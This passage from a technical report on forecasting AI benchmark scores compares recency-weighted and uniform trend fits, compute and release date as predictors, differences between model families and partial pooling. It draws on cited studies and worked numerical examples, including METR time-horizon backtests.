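At the historical growth rate, all three splits give nearly the same total, close to the frontier trend of 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured directly. The splits differ in how much of that total comes from compute growth. The rest, expressed as a yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, has central estimates of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, with a full range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Even so, if compute growth halved, every split would predict a gain of at least 0.42 a year, whereas a fit on compute alone would predict about 0.29.

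A forecaster who has an outside estimate of b can subtract b·c from each score. This leaves a + g·t, an ordinary trend against date, and kernel weights can then track changes in g. The fit still needs the date term, because a weighted average without it would lag. With g = 6 points per year and a six-month half-life, that average's forecast for one year ahead would be about 10 points too low.

The method assumes that algorithmic progress adds the same amount at every scale. Ho and colleagues point out that better methods might instead raise b, so large training runs would gain more than small ones. A date term with a single g would not capture that change, but recency weights would if the recent models covered a wide enough range of compute.

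### Weighting narrows the range of compute

Recent models often span too little compute to estimate its effect precisely. With compute growing by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, frontier models from the last three years span 1.8 orders of magnitude, and those from the last year only 0.6. With eight models a year and a residual standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the slope is 0.8 points per tenfold increase in compute over three years and 4.1 over one year. Exponential weights with a six-month half-life put three quarters of their weight on the last year's models.

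Short windows cause another problem when compute varies around its trend, as it does in practice. Models released in the same month differ in compute but not in the methods available, so comparing them measures only b. The slope on compute therefore falls from near b + g/k towards b as the window shortens. With s = 0.3, the slope is 12.5 points per tenfold increase in compute for a three-year window and 7.5 for a one-year window.

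The second figure is closer to the true effect of compute, but it gives a worse forecast. Without a date term, the fit can account for algorithmic progress only through the inflated slope. If compute keeps growing at 0.6, the three-year fit's forecast for a year ahead is 3.8 points too low, and the one-year fit's is 6.8 points too low. Recency weighting can therefore make a compute-only forecast less accurate even when algorithmic progress is steady.

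Errors in the compute figures have a similar effect. Suppose true compute is exactly on trend but outside estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. The slope then falls from 15 to about 11 with a three-year window, and to less than 4 with a one-year window, where most of the apparent variation in compute is error. The newest closed models have the least reliable compute figures, so the one-year window would do even worse in practice.

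### Would algorithmic progress slow as well?

All of this treats g as independent of compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that g depends on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If experiments and training runs keep their shares of total compute, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

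This means g = m·k, so the apparent slope b + g/k becomes b + m, which no longer depends on k. With m = 10, the slope is 15 at any rate of growth. If growth slows to 0.3, the true gain is 4.5 points a year. The fit on compute alone would be right, and the fit with a fixed date term would be 3 points too high.

Past data fit both views equally well because compute has grown at a constant rate, and at a constant rate both views imply the same scores. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with log compute, with a similar slope across families and benchmarks. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within groups, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data. This supports a constant b, but it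 doesn't help choose between the two views because it doesn't test whether algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

The choice of predictor can shift long-range forecasts by years. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Under their model, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaches it at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple trend would suggest.

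Their model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. When an appendix adds labour to the model, a slowdown in compute has less effect if labour keeps growing. AI systems now do some of that labour. According to the website Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Globaia also reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If METR is right, g has risen without a rise in k, so the two are not strictly proportional. Since g would not be constant either, a forecaster would have reason to give recent models more weight when estimating it.

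When the slowdown is moderate, it is sensible to forecast with both versions and report the range. In the example, that range is 4.5 to 7.5 points a year, and no choice of bandwidth would narrow it.

### Refitting by period on open models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether the relationship between compute and scores changes over time. It refits the relationship in separate periods instead of using kernel weights, so each fit is a recent-only window that gives no weight to models from earlier periods.

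The researchers wanted to know what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, after the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a finished one. Their main data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. It covers six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (mixed reasoning), MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MUSR (multistep reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge).

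Instead of an average line, they fitted the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fail to exceed. This approximates the best that developers reliably achieve and ignores a few outliers. To fit it, they used a loss that penalises a curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a score as for passing the same distance above it. The curve is a sigmoid, an S shape that rises with log compute and then levels off:

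boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βc)))

where y₀ is the floor, L is the distance from floor to ceiling, and β can't be negative.

The paper divides the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. It fits the boundary to one period and tests it on the next, in three rolling splits. The calibration error is the gap between 98% and the share of models that fell below the boundary, averaged across bands of compute. The paper compares the sigmoid with a single constant that ignores compute, a separate constant for each band, and a more flexible rising curve.

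| Boundary | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period | Loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 4.1% | 3.6% | 0.0062 |
| Constant within each band of compute | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.0050 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.0049 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.0049 |

Compute clearly helps prediction, but the 2.2% figure is the error in the share of models under the curve, not in the predicted score. Only 2% of models should exceed the boundary, so a typical miss of 2.2 percentage points could mean that about twice as many did.

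On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the boundary stayed stable from one period to the next, with coverage within two points of its target. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, newer models exceeded the earliest boundary more often than expected. In the equation, g was small on the four stable tasks and clearly positive in mathematics. A forecaster would gain little from recency weights on those four tasks and would lose precision. In mathematics, a forecast based on old models would underestimate what a given amount of compute can now achieve.

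But the tests can't show much about a forecast a year or more ahead. Neighbouring periods are only about three months apart, so a drift of 6 points a year would have moved the boundary by about 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also restricted each test to amounts of compute that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolation, which forecasting frontier models always requires. They compared curve shapes within a window but not windows of different lengths, so the results don't show whether adding older periods would have helped.

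The periods also overlap because many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Versions of Llama 3 8B alone account for 167, 113, 156 and 197 entries in the four periods. A new version of an old base model has a recent date but old pretraining, which makes a boundary look more stable than it would for models trained from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues checked this directly in a separate evaluation of about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. They split the models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025 into those built on base families already on the leaderboard and those built on new families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old boundary still capped the best scores on most tasks in both groups. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the notable ones appear to come from the new families.

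On MATH Level 5, the boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end, with little improvement for models that used less compute. The slope therefore changed, as Ho and colleagues thought possible, whereas a single date term assumes an equal rise at every level of compute. This is the strongest evidence in this data for using recency weighting, or a term that lets the effect of compute change with date.

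The apparent drift also depends on the choice of predictor. When Zhang and colleagues used model size instead of compute, the attainable MMLU-Pro score at 13 billion parameters rose from 0.15 to 0.52 between the start and end of their data. When they used compute, the boundary on that benchmark was stable, probably because developers have trained later models of the same size on far more text, which raises compute but not size. Some of the apparent nonstationarity may therefore disappear with a better predictor, without reducing the effective sample size.

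Compute can also be a poor predictor. In a smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed, Zhang and colleagues found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA but showed no pattern on MATH Level 5 or on a set of mock olympiad-qualifying problems. No weighting of the models would yield a useful slope on the last two benchmarks.

### How close in compute the fitted models must be

A fit on compute also has to hold for training runs larger than any in the data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far such a fit can extrapolate when the training recipe doesn't change. They used Pythia, a family of eight small open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers saved copies of each model at many stages of training, so the results span about five orders of magnitude of compute.

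They tested each copy on 128 school-level word problems and 128 competition problems, and recorded the chance of at least one correct answer in K attempts. The curve they fitted was

−log(success rate) = E + A / F^α

where F is training compute and E is the part of the failure rate that more compute never removes. In the backtest, they fitted this curve to copies below a compute limit, predicted the result of the largest model (about 2 × 10²² FLOP), then raised the limit and repeated the test.

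The predictions became reliable once the largest copy used in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or about 1.5 when the model had 10,000 attempts. The estimated parameters were unstable when the gap was larger. Once the gap was small enough, the relative error levelled off at about 10% for both one attempt and 100. Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier compute at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so two orders of magnitude is almost three years of growth, and the gap in compute alone shouldn't make a forecast one or two years ahead unreliable.

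This result gives some support to including recent models, because the newest frontier models usually have the most compute. It doesn't support removing old ones, because the limit applied to the largest model in each fit, and every fit kept all the smaller copies. The result also doesn't include any algorithmic progress, since all the copies came from one recipe. When new recipes appear every few months, a limit of two orders of magnitude is probably too generous. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probability a model assigns to a correct worked solution is a more stable predictor than compute. Its parameters were stable across about five orders of magnitude, although its final predictions were no more accurate overall.

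### Date against compute in a backtest

If a model's release date captures both compute and algorithms, it may forecast frontier scores better than compute does. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested this on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted benchmark scores from compute or date, either directly or through an intermediate measure of general ability. One measure was the model's Elo rating, which comes from people's choices between pairs of answers. The other was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

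They sorted the models by release date into four groups and ran a rolling-origin test with three cutoffs, giving every earlier model full weight. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

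Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step methods and slightly worse in the direct one. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, not just frontier ones, compute had the smaller error, at 0.102 against 0.146 for date. This difference follows from the equation. Across all releases, compute distinguishes large models from small ones released in the same month. At the frontier, compute closely tracks date, and date also accounts for algorithmic progress.

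The sample is too small to establish the ranking firmly. Few frontier models fell in each test group, and some test periods lasted only two months. For the fits to compute, Pimpale and colleagues counted a model as frontier only if no model with less compute had scored higher. An efficient new model therefore removes older models that used more compute and scored lower, which works somewhat like recency weighting even though the fits don't weight models by age.

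For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from date and then benchmark score from Elo rating, because developers no longer publish compute for most frontier models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that agents with a simple setup would solve 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the highest scores published by then. The forecast for the best agents was thus about six points too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because it left out the new reasoning models. This is a weak test of their method because it covers only one benchmark, which is near its ceiling, and it doesn't test compute as a predictor because the forecast didn't use compute.

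### Why newer models score higher at equal compute

The date term stands for everything that improves scores at fixed compute, and some of that may not be general progress. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined one such cause in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles benchmark tasks, such as multiple-choice questions or worked mathematics problems. This differs from cheating because the models needn't have seen the test questions.

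They evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU (knowledge, in multiple-choice form) and GSM8K (school-level word problems). Their regression has the same form as the equation above, but with a single step in November 2023 in place of a steady yearly gain:

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log F − c_e) + θN

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, c_e is the log compute at which models begin to beat it, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones. At equal compute, the newer models were ahead by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

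Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a percentage point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. They also created a similar lead artificially by giving only some of the older models task training, which put those models 9 and 22 points ahead of the rest on the two benchmarks.

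The format of the questions also mattered. On ARC, a set of science questions, newer models had no advantage when the test measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability. They led by 12 points when the same questions were presented as multiple choice, so better knowledge of science can't explain the lead.

This makes algorithmic progress look more like a jump than like drift. Once most developers prepare their models for the test tasks, the gain from doing so stops growing. A forecaster who used a short bandwidth in 2024 would have mistaken this jump for a faster trend and extended it. But the newer models show the right level for predicting future benchmark scores, because later models will probably have similar preparation. The regression already handles a jump by fitting separate levels with a shared slope.

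The result is limited because the models predate the spread of reasoning training, and the adjusted scores still showed a modest improvement in the best results for a given amount of compute. The adjustment may also remove some real ability along with the test preparation, since extra training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may teach mathematics.

The gain from preparation may also continue to grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining text for its similarity to chosen benchmarks. In training runs of up to 10²² FLOP, it matched the results of existing selection methods with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute. If frontier compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, that saving equals about four to eight months of growth. Targeting a single benchmark often lowered scores on the others, so a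 developer who uses such a method can move above the trend on some benchmarks and below it on others with the same compute and date.

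## Differences between model families

A developer that tunes its models to certain benchmarks will probably tune its next ones the same way, so its scores may stay above the general trend for years. Heterogeneity means lasting differences between families, in level or slope, that neither compute nor date explains. These differences matter for recency weighting because the newest models often come from only one or two families. If a fit relies on those models, one family's strengths can look like a change in the trend.

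### Where lasting differences come from

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark scores for 77 open base models from 21 families. They condensed the scores into a few measures of capability, the first of which explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within a family, that measure rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). The lines differed widely between families, because some families got much more capability from the same compute. So when a single line is fitted to all the models, models from the same family share much of their deviation from it.

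Model families differ partly because of their training data. The 21 families include Phi, which Microsoft trained on synthetic text, and StarCoder, which was trained mainly on code. Families also differ because of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared the Yi-1.5 base models with their chat versions. The chat versions were clearly better at following instructions but differed little in other skills. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the best attainable results on MMLU-Pro, but well below them on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Differences in post-training should therefore make families differ more in mathematics and instruction following than in general knowledge.

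Model size matters even at equal compute, because a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. Cai and colleagues estimate that mathematics scores depend more on the amount of training text, and common-sense reasoning scores more on model size. A family of small models trained on a lot of text should therefore score above the compute trend in mathematics and below it in common-sense reasoning. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also raises scores at a given compute, because the small model's compute figure usually leaves out the compute used for the larger model.

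Models can also use extra computation when they answer. Even simple repetition helps. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Reasoning models do more than repeat attempts, and at least one forecasting method failed when they arrived. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether judges calibrated on existing models could predict the capabilities of models released a semester later. Judges from before reasoning models appeared underestimated the mathematical ability of early-2025 reasoning models. The same method worked well on open models that were more capable than any in the calibration set, so the failure seems to have been caused by the new type of model rather than by higher scores.

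Preparation for the test can create a gap as well, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed.

Cai and colleagues scale their estimates of each skill so that family levels have a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out a small interaction term, a model needs about 2.3 times the size and 2.3 times the training text to gain one standard deviation in mathematics. This takes about five times the compute, or roughly a year of growth in frontier training compute. Frontier developers may differ less than this, because the 170 families in the data include many variants that outside groups fine-tuned from open models.

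### A new family that looks like faster progress

Suppose six models, again one per period, score 0, 3, 6, 9, 18 and 21. The first four belong to family A and the last two to family B. Both families gain 3 points a period, but B is always 6 points above A's trend. B's models will score 24 in period 6 and 30 in period 8. The last column gives the typical (root mean squared) error of the fitted value for period 8 if each past score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

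| Fit | Forecast for period 6 (true value 24) | Forecast for period 8 (true value 30) | Typical error for period 8 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform fit | 24.8 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Weights that halve each period | 26.1 | 35.8 | 6.8 |
| Last three models, equal weights | 28.0 | 40.0 | 11.5 |
| Separate level for each family, shared slope | 24.0 | 30.0 | 3.3 |

The upward jump from family A to family B makes a single fitted line too steep, as any such jump would, and in this case recency weights make it even steeper. Fitting a separate level for each family avoids this because it estimates the slope only from comparisons within a family.

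In the earlier example, where the pace really did change, the scores were 0, 3, 6, 9, 16 and 23, and the halving weights helped. The two sets of scores differ by only 2 points in each of the last two periods, which is no more than the assumed noise, but the right forecast for period 6 is 30 in the earlier example and 24 in this one. A forecaster who looks only at dates and scores could hardly tell the two apart, so knowing which family each model belongs to helps a great deal.

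### The effective number of families

Suppose each score is the general trend plus an offset u_f shared by everyone in family f, plus independent noise with variance σ². The offsets are independent and have variance τ². If the weights add up to 1, the fitted level at the centre of the data is a weighted average of the scores, so it includes each family's offset multiplied by that family's total share of the weight, W_f. The variance of the fitted level is then

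τ² Σ W_f² + σ² / n_eff

The first term depends only on how the weight is divided between families, however many models each one has. If three families have equal weight, with τ = 3 and σ = 2, increasing the number of models per family from two to 200 lowers the standard error of the level only from 1.9 to 1.7 points.

The effective number of families is 1 / Σ W_f², where W_f is family f's share of the total weight. Six equal shares give 6, while shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 / 0.38 = 2.6. If each developer counts as one family, a uniform fit to Epoch AI's eighteen frontier models has an effective number of families between 1.7 and 1.9, depending on how the five non-OpenAI models are divided among developers. That range may be too low, since OpenAI has changed its recipes several times since GPT-4.

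A forecast also extends the slope, so one family can have more influence than its share of the weight. In the two-family example, B has a third of the weight in the uniform fit, but the coefficients on its scores in the forecast for period 8 add up to 1.59. With halving weights they add up to 1.96, so if B's offset were one point higher, the forecast would rise by almost two points. These sums replace W_f when the error being calculated is that of a forecast.

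### When weighting helps

For the fitted level, recency weighting has a smaller expected squared error than the uniform fit if

(reduction in squared bias from drift) > τ² × (increase in Σ W_f²) + σ² × (increase in 1 / n_eff)

Suppose a uniform fit spreads its weight equally over six families and lags the current trend by 3 points. Recency weights reduce the lag to 1 point, but they give three families shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and lower the effective sample size from 24 to 10. If the noise in individual scores (σ) is 2 points, weighting helps as long as the standard deviation between families (τ) is below about 6 points. If the uniform fit lags by only 1 point and the weights reduce that to 0.3, τ must be below about 1.8. Noise has little effect on the first threshold, which depends mainly on how far the trend has moved compared with how much families typically differ.

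This condition concerns the general trend. The forecast of an actual model also depends on which family the model belongs to. If family g releases it, the offsets contribute

τ² (1 + Σ W_f² − 2W_g)

to the expected squared error, and W_g is zero for a new family. The table gives the part in brackets for the same two sets of shares.

| Family of the model to forecast | Six equal shares | Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
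|---|---|---|
| The family with a share of 0.5 under recency weights | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| The family with a share of 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| An old family with no weight left | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| A new family | 1.17 | 1.38 |

If most of the recent models come from the family being forecast, giving them more weight can improve the estimate of the level even without drift. For a new family, the 1 in the formula is the same under every weighting, so it cancels when weightings are compared and leaves the original condition. But it also keeps the error at or above τ at any bandwidth.

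The two-family example is consistent with the first row, even though the halving weights gave a worse forecast for B. They raised B's share from 33% to 76%, which improved the level. At the centre of the data, the weighted line is 1.4 points below B's true line, while the uniform line is 4.0 below. But the weighted slope was 4.8 instead of 3, and extending it added more error than the better level removed. With a slope of 3, the halving weights would have given a better forecast than the uniform weights.

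Forecasts of the frontier are harder to classify, because the frontier is set by the best of several families. If offsets are normally distributed, the best of five families is on average 1.16τ above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54τ above it. A trend fitted to all releases misses this lead however the releases are weighted. A trend fitted to frontier models includes it, but only while the number of serious competitors stays about the same. Going from five families to ten would raise the frontier by 0.38τ on average, even if the underlying trend didn't change.

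The forecast's accuracy also depends on which model family sets the next record. If the current leader sets it, recent data cover that family well. If a rival sets it, the rival must beat the leader's best score, so a forecast from the leader's trend line may be too low. Treating that jump as a faster rate of progress would then make later forecasts too high.

### Why replacement hides the difference between drift and heterogeneity

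In the two-family example, A stopped releasing models when B started, so the scores fit two explanations equally well. B may be 6 points better than A, or a new technique may have raised every developer's scores by 6 points in period 4. Both explanations predict a score of 24 for B's next model. For a new model from A, the first predicts 18 and the second predicts 24.

Demographers have the same problem with age, calendar year and year of birth, because year of birth is calendar year minus age. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that raising the slopes of the age and birth-year effects by some amount and lowering the slope of the calendar-year effect by the same amount doesn't change the fitted values. Demographers can separate only the effects' departures from a straight line. For AI models, a family's launch corresponds to year of birth, time since launch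 to age, and release date to calendar year. If each new family starts higher than the last, forecasters can't tell from the data how much of the steady rise comes from better families and how much from progress that all developers share.

Overlapping release dates can show whether B is better than A or all models have improved. If A also releases a model in period 5, a score of 15 would mean that B is better, while a score of 21 would mean that everyone has improved. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of 2.8, so a 6-point gap in a single pair would be suggestive at best. Averaging the gap over four such pairs would lower the standard error to 1.4.

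Frontier selection discards much of this evidence. A's model with a score of 15 would not set a record, so a frontier series would exclude it. A forecaster who fits the trend to frontier models should still use the other releases to estimate how families differ.

The distinction also affects how far ahead the separate-level fit is useful. Suppose a new family replaces the old one every four periods, each 6 points above the last. The model in period 8 belongs to a new family, C, and scores 36. The separate-level fit still forecasts 30, while the uniform fit gives 33.5 and the halving weights give 35.8. The ranking of the three methods has reversed because part of the long-run progress now comes from new families, and the separate-level fit leaves that part out of its slope. A forecaster therefore needs to decide whether to predict the next model in a family or the best model after several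 changes of family.

### Separate levels, partial pooling and weights within families

Statisticians describe the choice between one fit and several as a choice of how much to pool the data. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) sets out the usual three options. Complete pooling gives all groups the same parameters, as a single trend line does. No pooling estimates each group separately. Partial pooling gives each group its own parameters but treats them as draws from a common distribution. The tutorial describes complete pooling as more robust than no pooling for predicting unseen data. This makes sense for AI, because fitting a separate line to each existing family provides no forecast for a new family.

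With partial pooling, a family's estimated offset is its average distance from the general trend, multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ² / n_f)

where n_f is the number of models in the family. With τ = 3 and σ = 2, the factor is 69% for one model, 82% for two and 92% for five. If a new family's first model scores 6 points above the trend, the estimate puts the family 4.2 points above it, on the view that some of the 6 points is probably luck. If families differed less, with τ = 1, the estimate would be only 1.2 points. A family without any models gets an offset of zero, so its forecast is the general trend with a wide interval. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes this as borrowing information across observations, which steadies the estimates for groups with little data.

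Partial pooling also limits a large family's influence on the general level. Each family's average gets a weight proportional to 1 / (τ² + σ² / n_f). With the same values of τ and σ, a family of thirteen models counts only 1.4 times as much as a family of one, compared with thirteen times as much in a uniform fit.

τ is the weak point because it is hard to estimate from a few families. Even with perfectly measured offsets, the standard error of the τ² estimate is about 63% of its value with six families, compared with 11% with 170. A forecaster of frontier models would do better to take τ from a large set of open models and adjust it by judgement than to estimate it from a handful of developers.

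Recency weights can still play a part. With a separate level for each family and a kernel weight w_i for each model, the shared slope is

b = Σ w_i (t_i − t̄_f)(y_i − ȳ_f) / Σ w_i (t_i − t̄_f)²

where t̄_f and ȳ_f are the weighted averages within the model's own family. A constant difference between families cancels out, so a change of family can't look like a change of pace. In the two-family example, any choice of weights gives a slope of 3.

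If the pace within families does change, giving recent models more weight improves the forecast modestly. Suppose B's two models had scored 18 and 23, a gain of 5 a period, and its next one will score 28. Switching from equal to halving weights raises the shared slope from 3.2 to 3.9 and the forecast from 25.3 to 26.5. The slope is still estimated less precisely than with a single line, because fitting a separate level for each family discards all comparisons between A and B. Under equal weights, this raises the slope's standard error from 0.5 to 0.9 points a period. A family with only one model contributes nothing to the slope.

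### Scaling laws with family levels

The AI research closest to these remedies predicts scores from compute, size and training text instead of release date. Ruan and colleagues let each family have its own level and slope:

capability = θ_f log C + ν_f

where C is training compute, θ_f is the family's gain per unit of log compute and ν_f is its level. They assumed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and that the relationship between capability and performance on harder tasks is the same for all. This let them combine families in one fit. But they noted that most families offer only three to five models, which is little data for a slope of their own. Their forecasts for harder tasks therefore start from a model's known scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they can't predict a model that nobody has trained yet.

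*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) made that possible by using the same slopes for every family. Each family has its own level for each of a few skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, but size and training text have the same effect on a given skill in every family. One model is then enough to estimate a new family's levels. This is the separate-level fit from the two-family example, with compute in place of time.

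Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on twelve benchmarks with data from 30 families. For each test family, they fitted Sloth to the other families plus the test family's smallest model, then predicted the performance of its larger models. Sloth's errors were mostly similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. On some benchmarks, though, a version with a common level for all families did about as well, so the extra parameters for family differences aren't always justified. The researchers say the method's main limitation is that it usually needs at least one model from the target family.

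Cai and colleagues used partial pooling, replacing the fixed family levels with random draws from a normal distribution. They fitted four skills to 285 models and produced 95% prediction intervals for models such as Llama 3 70B, leaving each predicted model out of the fit but keeping its smaller relatives. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. Most of the intervals' width came from variation in scores at a given skill level, not from uncertainty about the parameters, so more data would narrow them only a little. The test covers the easier case, where the model's family is already known. The slopes are still the same for every family, and the paper lists family-specific slopes as future work.

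None of these three models includes release date. If methods improve for everyone, newer families get higher levels, and general progress appears as a difference between families. To forecast a trend over time, a forecaster would have to add a date term and then rely on families whose releases overlap in time to separate general progress from family differences.

### Predicting families outside the data

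The hardest test of a fit is predicting the scores of a model family it didn't include, and this test matters most to a forecaster who expects new training recipes. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on new base-model families and found that the old boundary held on most tasks but not in mathematics. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller one. They fitted a curve to twelve versions of two Llama 2 models, using compute and prompt length as predictors, then applied it to five other models. The table gives the actual score minus the prediction, in points out of 100.

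| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (same family) | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The predictions miss by an average of 1.9 points for the larger Llama 2 model and 6.8 points for the models from other families. This only suggests how much family matters, because the comparison includes just one model from the same family. In arithmetic, all four models from other families beat the prediction. They are all newer than Llama 2, so general improvements in methods could explain this as well as differences between families could.

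The three Gemma models' errors in common sense go from +26.0 to −9.9 as the models get larger, so a separate level for Gemma, which would move the whole curve up or down, would not fix them. The family's scores respond differently to compute, at least relative to this curve, so the fit would need a separate slope too.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found a larger loss of prediction accuracy on unfamiliar models. They fitted standard S-shaped curves, which predict task scores from a model's average error on ordinary text, to 144 training runs. They tested the curves on the Pythia family and on OLMo-Hybrid, which has a different architecture. The prediction errors were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models, even though the predictions used the true text error at every point.

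Hu and colleagues' own method, a neural network, had the smallest errors in every test, including on the unfamiliar families. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the standard curves. But it uses the scores from the first 20% of each training run to predict the rest. Those scores provide some information about the new family's level, much as one small model does for Sloth. A forecaster predicting next year's frontier has no such scores.

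Data from the right family doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) defines a family strictly, as models trained in the same way that differ only in scale, and predicts its largest members from its smallest. Standard curves missed by a median of 21 percentage points, largely because small models score near zero on hard benchmarks, so their scores show no trend. Giving the models part of the solution as a hint made their scores informative, and fitting the scores from all hint levels together cut the median error to 4.3 points. When near-zero scores are the problem, recency weights would reduce the influence of uninformative old models, but easier versions of the test would make those models useful.

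## Time horizons: the long-run trend against the recent one

METR's time horizons provide the closest thing to a real test of fitting trends only to recent frontier AI models. In March 2025 METR published a long-run doubling time alongside signs of a faster recent one, and developers have since released enough models to compare the two. The recent fits use a hard cutoff, so they don't directly test kernel weights.

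### Two rates from March 2025

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also fitted a line to just the models from 2024 and 2025, of which there were only about six. The second fit moved the date when AI should complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability about 2.5 years earlier. They saw reasons to think the recent trend would predict better, but kept the long-run rate as their headline estimate.

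The 2.5-year change in date gives a rough idea of the faster rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. If a working month is 160 hours, month-long tasks were 7.3 doublings away, or 4.3 years at seven months per doubling. Subtracting the 2.5 years leaves 1.8 years, or about three months per doubling.

Kwa and colleagues pointed out that if every measured time horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast dates would move by only about two years. The choice of which models to fit therefore mattered more than an error of that size.

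To show which rate predicted better, the table extends Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon at each rate and compares the results with measurements of four later models. Nearly all the later measurements come from METR's enlarged task suite of January 2026. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Measured horizon (95% interval) | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every three months |
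|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 121 (74–201) | 71 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 (117–480) | 102 | 208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 (170–729) | 146 | 477 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | about 720 (318–3,960) | 185 | 830 |

The long-run forecasts all fall below the measured intervals and are too low by a factor of 2.4 on average. The recent-rate forecasts all fall within the intervals and miss by a factor of 1.25 on average.

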